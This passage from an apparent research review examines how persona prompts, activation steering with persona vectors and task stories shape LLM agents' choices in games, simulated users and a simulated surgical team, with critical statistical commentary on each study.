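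The agreeable persona roughly doubled agreement for GPT-4o and Claude, which is evidence against the idea that models are already too agreeable for such a persona to matter. This makes the choice of task a likelier reason for the weak sycophancy result. An experimenter could test this by giving the dilemmas to a model with a persona in the style of *Homo silicus*, such as "You only care about agreeing with the user". If the model then switched its answers, that would show that persona text can affect choices on this task, but that its wording has to bear on the choice.

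### Traits measured from recorded runs

A bargaining game and a card task are artificial. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for traits in records of agents doing assigned tasks such as fixing software, using tools and answering customers. They collected 345,667 runs and drew a sample of 27,803 from 80 models.

A language model labelled what the agent did at each step, such as planning or analysing a result, and a word-counting program measured how the agent wrote. This gave 318 features for each run, for example how often planning follows evaluation. Zhao and colleagues then subtracted the average effects of the task and of the software running the agent, and kept a feature only if it passed three checks:

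- It comes out much the same in two random halves of a model's runs on one task.
- Differences between models on one task recur on others.
- Models differ enough on it, compared with the variation among one model's own runs.

Factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together, reduced the 79 features that passed to six traits. *Planful* agents state their next move at almost every step, and *deliberate* ones analyse what they have just seen before acting. The other four traits describe language: *talkative*, *responsible*, *energetic* and *absolutist*.

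The models' questionnaire answers hardly predicted these six traits. The average absolute correlation between the traits and the self-rated Big Five was 0.11. Extraversion and energetic language correlated at 0.07, and conscientiousness and planfulness at 0.12, whereas matched pairs in people reach about 0.30. The pair for agreeableness correlated in the wrong direction. The reported p-values imply roughly 65 models, so the 95 per cent interval for the extraversion pair runs from about −0.18 to 0.31, and a correlation as strong as the human one is just possible for that pair.

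The behaviour measured is mostly wording. An agent counts as responsible if it often writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks", regardless of what it does to the user's files. Even planfulness is measured by the plans an agent states. It correlates with task success (r = 0.38), but newer models are also more planful, so general progress may explain part of the correlation.

Zhao and colleagues compared models without varying the persona, so their results don't show what a persona prompt would change. The results do support the finding that self-description is a poor guide to behaviour. They also suggest that a model has its own tendencies across tasks, which any persona has to counteract. Running the same analysis on one model with and without a persona file would show whether the file changes the model's profile.

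### Finding a trait inside a model

A persona prompt also changes the numbers a model computes before it produces a word. Each layer of the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. A *persona vector* is a direction in the space of these activations that is associated with a trait. Chen and colleagues (2025) applied persona vectors to traits such as sycophancy and "evil". In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) used them to study the choices of Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model.

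To find a direction for altruism, they gave the model 50 moral dilemmas and repeated each one under ten different instructions, five encouraging altruism and five discouraging it. Another model rated each reply from 0 to 100 for altruism. They kept the pairs in which the altruistic reply scored at least 50 and its counterpart less than 50, averaged the activation over the words of each reply, and took the mean difference:

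v = mean of (a₊ − a₋)

Here a₊ is the activation for an altruistic reply and a₋ is the activation for its counterpart. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the activations average (4, 1) for altruistic replies and (1, 1) for their counterparts, then v is (3, 0), so altruism shows up only in the first number.

To score a new reply, they multiply its activation by v, number by number, and add up the products. An activation of (2, 5) scores 6, and one of (0, 5) scores 0. When Sun and Zhang put altruistic instructions before six economic games, the scores rose, and so did the amounts given away. So the persona text measurably changes the model's internal activity, and this change accompanies the change in its choices. Selfish instructions produced about the same scores as no instructions. Either the model is selfish by default, or selfishness is not simply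 the opposite direction to altruism.

These scores measure a reply the model has already written. To test whether they predict a reply, a researcher would take the activation at the last word of the prompt, before the model starts to reply, and compare its score with the choice that follows.

### Steering without persona text

Sun and Zhang also changed the activation directly. While the model wrote its reply, they added a multiple of the vector at layer 20 of 28:

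a′ = a + βv

In a dictator game with 100 dollars, the model gave away 15 dollars on average at β = 0 and up to 55 at β = 3. The prompt was the same each time and contained no persona or sentence about altruism. The result therefore shows that the direction itself affects the choice, whereas a correlation between activation and generosity could have been a by-product of the prompt.

Steering away from altruism worked less well. Offers fell slightly as β decreased to −2, but in two games they rose again at lower values. At extreme values, the reasons the model gave no longer matched its choices, and it sometimes switched from English to Chinese.

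Even at milder settings, steering a model's internal activity could change its words and choices in opposite directions. Sun and Zhang built another vector, for forgiveness, and tried it in a game where the model decides how much money to entrust to a partner who has let it down before. With stronger steering, a model judge rated the replies as more forgiving, but the steered model entrusted less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence with small, careful sums of around 30 dollars.

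Internal steering can be more precise than a persona prompt. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) asked a model to choose between a stock-market fund and US government bonds. Prompts describing risk aversion and steering along an internal feature both made the model more cautious. But the prompts also activated unrelated concepts, and strengthening them changed the choice less smoothly than strengthening the steering did. In a swap test, a new persona may likewise introduce associations that the experimenter didn't mean to vary.

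Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared persona prompts with internal steering on Llama 3.3 70B. In one task, the model chose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of winning n tokens, with n between 10 and 180. Someone indifferent to risk would start to gamble when n passes 100. Across this task and three others, internal steering often worked better than a basic persona prompt. The advantage shrank when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning, so persona text may sometimes have a weak effect only because it is too simple.

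None of these experiments tests steering on a character who lives among others. In the games, the model makes single decisions that don't affect later prompts. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses branching social scenarios, in which each action determines the next situation, but the endings are prepared in advance. In a simulated town like Smallville, other characters would remember a steered agent's generosity and might ask for more.

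Such an experiment would need access to the model's activations, which the hosted model behind Smallville did not provide. But the seed description could stay the same in every run, and the researchers could switch the vector off at any time step. Plans and memories that the model wrote while the vector was on would, however, remain in the memory stream.

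## Persona and task story compared in games with identical choices

An agreeable persona affected bargaining much more than it affected responses to the moral dilemmas in *The Personality Illusion*. The two tasks offer different choices, so comparing them can't show whether a persona loses its effect when only the subject changes. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) tests this with three games that have the same choices but different stories.

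### Three investigations with the same rules

In the disease game, the agent is a tenth-grade student investigating an outbreak on a tropical island. In the IT game, it is a support engineer with an urgent ticket, and in the mansion game, it is a detective looking for a stolen diamond. Each game has four stages, in which the agent names the type of problem, identifies the problem, traces its source and resolves it.

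At every turn, the agent picks from a menu of options to read a document, talk to a character, run a test, or move to another of six locations. It can use each document, character or test only once per stage and has a limited number of turns, so it has to be selective. Between stages, the program clears the agent's context and passes on only its last answer. The game engine labels every option by type, so no model judge has to interpret what the agent did.

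The ten personas come from theories of learning styles. The sociable one "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", and others are methodical, quick, hands-on or focused on the big picture. Each persona consists of a description of about 80 words and a short reminder at each stage, with the same text in all three games. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B each played seven scenarios of each game three times with every persona, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

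The table shows how GPT-4o divided its actions, in per cent. The last column is what remains after the other three.

| Game | Read | Talk | Test | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 24 | 29 | 6 | 41 |
| IT | 58 | 6 | 7 | 29 |
| Mansion | 39 | 18 | 19 | 24 |

The other two models also talked most in the disease game, read most in the IT game and tested most in the mansion. Wang and colleagues call these tendencies *narrative priors* and think models learned them from writing in which medical staff consult people, engineers read documentation and detectives gather forensic evidence.

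The number of characters and documents differs slightly between the games, but not enough to explain the pattern. An agent that talked to every character and read every document once would spend 37 per cent of those actions on talking in the disease game and 29 per cent in the IT game. GPT-4o spent about 55 per cent on talking in the disease game and 9 per cent in the IT game.

### What a share of variance measures

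To compare the influence of story and persona, Wang and colleagues calculated what share of the variation in behaviour each explains:

η² = (squared deviations due to one factor) / (all squared deviations)

Suppose a sociable agent talks in 35 per cent of its actions in the disease game and 11 per cent in the IT game, while a reserved agent talks in 25 and 1 per cent (invented numbers). The overall average is 18 per cent. The two games average 30 and 6 per cent, each 12 points from the overall average, and the two personas average 23 and 13 per cent, each 5 points from it. Squaring these distances gives 144 and 25, which add up to 169, so the task story accounts for 144/169, or 85 per cent, of the variation and the persona for 15 per cent.

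In the actual games, story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as persona for reading, talking and testing. For moving, Llama was an exception, with persona explaining slightly more than story (0.25 against 0.21). Because variance is calculated from squared differences, these ratios are larger than the ratios between the underlying shifts in behaviour. In the invented example, the story explains almost six times as much variance as the persona, but changing the story moves the agent only 2.4 times as far. Ratios of 5 and 31 correspond to typical shifts about 2.2 and 5.6 times as large, so the story still had a clearly larger effect.

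The ratio also depends on which stories and personas the researchers chose. A disease outbreak and a broken computer system are very different stories, while all ten personas are willing investigators who differ in how they like to learn. Including a persona that distrusted everyone and refused to speak would have increased the share due to persona.

The story changes the setting and also makes the agent a student, an engineer or a detective. Occupation is normally part of a persona, and a model might well have a schoolchild ask adults for help and an engineer open the log files. Part of the effect that the study attributes to the story may therefore come from the role. Putting the student into the IT game would show how much of the effect the role explains.

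Identical rules do not guarantee that the games reward the same behaviour. In the IT game, reading more correlated with success for all three models (0.32 to 0.35), so its documents may contain more of the answer than those in the other games. An agent that finds useful logs early has a reason to keep reading, whatever the genre.

Wang and colleagues argue that narrative priors are mostly not sensible adaptations, because the favoured action often correlated with failure in the other two games. The correlation with success was −0.29 for GPT-4o's talking in the disease game and −0.25 for GPT-OSS's testing in the mansion. But Llama's talking in the disease game correlated positively with success (+0.18), and GPT-4o's testing in the mansion had almost no correlation with it. A negative correlation also doesn't show that talking harmed the investigation, since an agent may start asking around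 because it is already stuck.

### Strong effects within a story

Within a single game, the personas had large effects. Their success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and for Llama in the disease game the differences between personas were far larger than chance would produce. In the IT game, persona explained up to 64 per cent of the variation, averaged over the measures of behaviour. Persona text can therefore still matter to a designer who works with a single setting, even though story dominated the pooled results.

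The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise the persona from 16 measures of a session, such as the share of talking, the number of turns and how often the agent revisited a place. When trained and tested on the same game, it identified the right persona in about 32 per cent of sessions, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It recognised the sociable persona in 90.5 per cent of the IT sessions. When they trained it on one game and tested it on another, accuracy fell to 10.4 per cent.

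The classifier's mistakes suggest that this fall may come from differences between the games rather than from personas failing to carry over. In four of the six pairings of games, it labelled most sessions as the sociable persona. When trained on the IT game and tested on the disease game, it did so for 97 per cent of sessions. Ordinary agents in the disease game probably talk as much as the sociable persona does in the IT game. A classifier that gives every session the same label will score exactly 10 per cent, even if the personas still differ from each other.

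### Consistency and behavioural anchors

A fairer measure compares each persona with the others in the same game. For every measure of behaviour, Wang and colleagues calculated

z = (persona's average − game's average) / standard deviation in that game

This gives each persona a profile of 16 numbers per game. They then correlated the profiles for each pair of games and averaged the three correlations to measure consistency. A consistency of 1 would mean a persona departs from the average in the same way in every game, and 0 would mean its profile in one game doesn't predict its profile in another.

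The sociable persona was the most consistent on average, at +0.44, and the big-picture persona was the least, at −0.13. Scores varied widely between models. The decisive persona scored +0.73 in Llama and −0.15 in GPT-OSS, and the sociable persona scored +0.80 in Llama and +0.22 in GPT-4o. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels, 5 per cent of the results were above +0.33, so GPT-4o's +0.22 could easily be chance.

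A *behavioural anchor* is a measure on which a persona departs from the average by more than 0.3 standard deviations, in the same direction in all three games. In Llama, the sociable persona has six anchors, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its wording, since "conversation" points directly to the talk option. The big-picture persona has none, and its description of high-level thinking doesn't point to any particular option.

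The number of anchors explained 65 per cent of the variation in consistency across the 30 combinations of model and persona. However, the number of anchors and the consistency measure both come from the same z-scores. A persona whose behaviour leans the same way in every game will almost inevitably have correlated profiles, so this result is weak evidence about the wording.

Counting how many action words from the researchers' list appear in each persona's description gives a more independent check, with mixed results. The quick persona's description contains none, but this persona ranks second in consistency because it skims and moves on in every game. The description of the persona that wants to cover everything contains four, but this persona ranks ninth because those words together cover every type of action. Consistency seems to depend on whether the description favours some options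 over others, which it can do without naming them.

### Taking "conversation" out of a persona

Wang and colleagues tested the wording directly by rewriting the sociable persona without the words "conversation" and "discussion". In the new version, the persona "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". GPT-4o played 63 sessions with each version. The table shows the correlations between the persona's profiles in each pair of games.

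| Games compared | Original wording | Abstract wording |
|---|---|---|
| Disease and IT | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Disease and mansion | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| IT and mansion | +0.76 | +0.22 |
| Mean | +0.22 | +0.01 |

Wang and colleagues describe the fall in the mean as a 95 per cent drop, but the percentage is large because the starting value is small. Nearly all of the change comes from one pair of games, and the original persona was never consistent between the disease game and the other two. The 95 per cent interval for the fall of 0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) narrowly excludes zero. Llama's sociable persona would have been a better test because it started at +0.80.

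The effect is clearer in how much the agent talked. With the original wording, the sociable persona talked 0.31 standard deviations more than average in the disease game, 0.88 more in the IT game and 0.72 more in the mansion. With the abstract wording, the figures were 0.12, 0.34 and 0.15. The abstract wording removed 60 to 80 per cent of the extra talking, but the agent still talked more than average in every game.

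The rewrite also replaced plain English with academic jargon in both the description and the reminders. GPT-4o may have talked less because the prompt no longer named the action, or because "intersubjective knowledge construction" is an obscure way to describe a sociable person. Two more versions could separate these explanations. One would keep the jargon but put "conversation" back. The other would describe the same person in plain words that name no option, such as "she is happiest working things out in company".

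The consistency of a second persona, which wants to cover every source, fell from +0.862 to +0.370 when the researchers removed its concrete action words. The three-game average implies that its consistency between the IT game and the mansion hardly changed, from about 0.88 to 0.82, so the loss again depends on which games one compares. Elsewhere, the paper reports a consistency of −0.00 for the same persona in GPT-4o over the same three games, which fits its rank of ninth. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from the starting value of +0.862.

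The sociable persona's result fits the narrow reading of the instruction account, that a model matches words in its prompt to options on its list. The extra talking that remained after the rewrite doesn't fit it, unless "exchange" and "dialogic" were close enough to "talk" for the model to match them.

### Explicit orders and nameless actions

If wording that points to an action affects agents' choices, a direct order should affect them more. Wang and colleagues replaced the personas with orders to devote at least 60 per cent of actions to a single type, either reading, talking or testing. The orders raised the share of the named action in eight of the nine combinations of order and game. Under the same order, that share still differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between the highest and lowest game, compared with 13 to 33 points for the three actions without orders.

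The order to test had no effect in the mansion. The paper's explanation is that the crime story had already raised testing as high as it could go. But tests made up less than a fifth of GPT-4o's actions there, and the order required 60 per cent. An agent can use each test only once per stage, so there may not have been enough tests to reach that share. Without a count of the available tests, we can't tell whether the agent ignored the order or ran out of tests.

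Another experiment replaced the verbs in the menu with codes, so that "talk" became ACTION_BETA. Talking in the disease game rose from 31 to 52 per cent of actions, although it should have fallen if the word "talk" had been attracting agents in a medical setting. Reading in that game fell from 29 to 4 per cent, while reading in the IT game stayed at 59 per cent. Testing in the mansion rose from 18 to 32 per cent, but with only seven sessions per game this increase could be due to chance. The verbs therefore don't seem to cause the narrative priors. The experiment doesn't show how the codes affected the personas. The sociable persona would have been an obvious one to test, because the codes remove the word that "conversation" is supposed to match.

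The researchers also tried to predict a narrative prior. They expected agents inspecting a restaurant kitchen to talk more than the average for the first three games, since cooks work in teams. GPT-4o agents did, at 21 per cent against an average of 18. The test was easy to pass because the IT game's 6 per cent pulls the average down. Agents in the kitchen talked only slightly more than those in the mansion.

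All four games are investigations in fixed stages, and newer models have replaced the three that played them. It is unclear how far the ratio of 5 to 31 applies to a simulated town, where a character chooses between far more than four types of action and the setting stays the same for the whole run. Every character there shares the same story, so its influence can't be compared with the persona's in the same way.

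### Persona text that changes how a simulated user writes

Other researchers have removed or reworded parts of a persona to find out which parts matter, though some measured only how the agent writes. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) simulated customers who contact a company's automated service agent. They wrote two versions of each of eight personas, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer. One version used adjectives, a description and example phrases. The other specified how often features of style should appear, such as frequent hedging and no slang, and added rules about what the customer must and must not do.

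To test whether the personas matched their specifications, they ranked the eight personas on each feature, once by specified rate and once by observed rate, and measured the agreement with Kendall's τ. A τ of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. Explicit rates raised τ from 0.15 to 0.57 in GPT-5 mini and from 0.24 to 0.63 in Claude Opus 5. The Gemini models stayed near 0 with or without them, so the effect of explicit wording depends on the model.

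Konnelly and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini without the block of rules. On the conversations they could compare, τ was 0.18 with adjectives, 0.49 with rates alone and 0.62 with rates and rules. The rates account for about 70 per cent of the improvement. The rules, which partly serve to suppress the model's usual assistant manner, account for the rest. The customers didn't always sound natural, and some expressed politeness by repeating "Thank you so much!" The measures don't cover whether a frustrated customer rejected an offer or gave up sooner.

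*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated people asking a software agent for help. The full prompt contains personality traits, human flaws, behaviour parameters such as message length, and background facts about the user's situation, called "connected memories". The researchers compared the full prompt with five reduced versions for each of 40 personas, for a total of 240 conversations.

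| Text removed | Measures that changed significantly (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Personality traits | 1 |
| Human flaws | 1 |
| Behaviour parameters | 0 |
| All three of these | 5 |
| Connected memories | 4 |

With 30 comparisons, one or two would look significant by chance, so the single results for traits and flaws are weak evidence. Removing all three parts together had a clear effect. Lv and colleagues conclude that the parts overlap and stand in for each other. Testing a persona one sentence at a time can make each sentence appear useless when the others carry the same information.

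Of the prompt's individual parts, the background facts, or memories, mattered most. With the full prompt, a user's later messages were on average 80 per cent as long as the first one. Without the memories they were 58 per cent as long, apparently because users put everything they knew into the opening message. Deciding how much to reveal and when is a kind of choice, but the study measures it by length. The other measures also concern style and pacing: vocabulary, message length and its variability, number of turns, and changes of topic.

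Lv and colleagues also trained an assistant on conversations from the full and reduced prompts. It scored 76.2 per cent on their benchmark before training and 80.3 per cent after training on conversations from the full prompt. With the reduced prompts, it scored 78.9 per cent without the memories and 78.2 per cent without flaws and traits. The persona text evidently made the conversations more useful for training. But these scores measure the assistant, not the simulated users, so they don't show which decisions the users made differently.

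### Choices with and without a persona

*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested products and documents on simulated users for companies. In one study, 800 simulated professionals reviewed the same patient's eligibility for a clinical trial, and each chose what to check first. With personas, 99.5 per cent of the pharmacists run on GPT-5.6 Sol chose to check whether the patient's medication was compatible, and all the molecular specialists chose the genetic evidence. Without personas, 58 to 63 per cent of each group chose a complete check of the eligibility rules.

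The researchers measure the association between profession and choice with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It fell from 0.928 with personas to 0.063 without them. A fall to nearly zero was inevitable, because without the persona text only an identification number distinguished a pharmacist from a molecular specialist. 800 random answers would give a V of about 0.06 on average. The change in the pharmacists' choice is more informative, but their profiles specified their professional responsibilities and what they should consider in a review, which is close to telling them the answer.

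A study of contract letters by Zhu and colleagues is less circular. They had simulated clients of an accounting firm read versions of a letter with revised terms, and counted how many would sign it as written or with minor changes.

| Revised terms | With personas | Without personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only | 11.50% | 46.25% |
| Liability and payment | 28.75% | 30.75% |

Adding the payment terms raised acceptance by 17.25 points with personas and lowered it by 15.50 points without them. Almost all of this reversal comes from the letter with only the liability terms revised, which far fewer clients accepted when they had a persona. The researchers deliberately varied the clients' economic motives and levels of trust, and none of the 100 most hostile clients accepted the letter with both revisions. But the program also assembled the prompts differently in the two conditions, so the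 researchers don't attribute the whole reversal to the personas.

Persona text doesn't shift every judgment by the same amount or in the same direction. In a test of opening messages for a music and wellbeing service, asking users how they felt raised their trust by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale with personas and by 0.04 without. But it raised their intention to begin more without personas (0.35 points) than with them (0.27). These ratings and the acceptance of contract letters are stated intentions, since no client signed anything.

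Another of the studies measured how a simulated user's persona affected the assistant's service. Fifty simulated drivers each had two versions, one that volunteered its travel preferences to a car assistant and one that mentioned them only when asked. When the driver wanted to cancel a stop on the route, the assistant satisfied the preferences of the version that volunteered them 18 to 44 percentage points more often, depending on the model. The instruction about how the driver talked changed the service because the assistant acted on the preferences the driver stated.

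### Traits and rules for the head of a surgical team

*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of a persona's parts. It simulated a spine surgery department whose seven agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. Only the prompts of the chair and its deputy changed. The program generated the case reports and risk assessments once and replayed them word for word, so every version of the chair ruled on the same evidence.

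The researchers gave the chair either no persona or a consultative, autocratic or avoidant one. They wrote each persona once as rules of conduct and once as traits alone. The autocratic rules require the chair to decide quickly and reject objections briskly, while the traits describe someone whose self-esteem depends on being right. The trait version omits words such as "surgery", "test", "family" and "delay", so it names none of the options.

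The consultative chair ruled much like the chair without a persona. The table covers the other two chairs, though the paper reports some measures for only one of them.

| Measure | No persona | Autocratic: rules | Autocratic: traits | Avoidant: rules | Avoidant: traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings to operate now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% | 2% | 15% |
| Tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
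| Warning signs ignored | 50% | 72% | 50% | | |
| Plans with a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% | | |
| Family drawn into the decision | 0% | | | 78% | 7.5% |

Traits alone kept 57 per cent of the autocratic persona's effect on operating now and 76 per cent of the avoidant persona's effect. The traits name none of the available actions, yet they changed recorded decisions on fixed evidence. Steering therefore does not require a behavioural anchor in the wording, at least within one setting. The traits do suggest a direction, since a chair described as "drawn to avoiding what you fear" has an obvious reason to postpone an operation.

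The rules changed behaviour that the trait descriptions did not. The autocratic chair was described as inclined to stop weighing evidence once it had a view, but with this description it ignored no more warning signs than a chair without a persona, and it gave every plan a fallback. The avoidant chair was described as liking to spread responsibility, but with this description it rarely involved the family. Bai and colleagues suggest that training may suppress conduct that breaks medical norms unless a rule calls for it. However, the rules also describe that conduct as actions, which could explain the difference without any suppression.

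One patient was a 75-year-old man with a worsening gait, signs of fluid build-up in the brain and a compressed spinal cord. Without a persona, the chair chose surgery in one run, conservative care in another and more tests in the third. The autocratic chair with rules chose the same neck operation all three times and never mentioned the fluid. The three runs agreed in 85 per cent of all cases with this persona and in 50 per cent without one. But if a chair nearly always chooses surgery, its three runs will agree in about 81 per cent of cases by chance, so the persona made the decisions more uniform but not much more dependent on the patient.

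The effects kept their direction when the researchers reworded the rules and when they used a different model for the chair and deputy. On ten of the cases, changing the model moved the rate of immediate surgery by 3 to 20 points, less than adding an autocratic or avoidant persona did. The deputy's prompt changed together with the chair's, so the effects can't be attributed to either prompt alone.

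The personas mostly changed when the department would operate and had little effect on whether it would. Without a persona, the chair intended surgery at some point in every run, and the avoidant chair with rules still did so in 88 per cent. Its prompt told it to prefer the non-operative option, but it chose conservative care in only 2 of 60 runs and usually ordered more tests first. Even a rule that names an option may not make the model choose it if the model has a strong default towards another.
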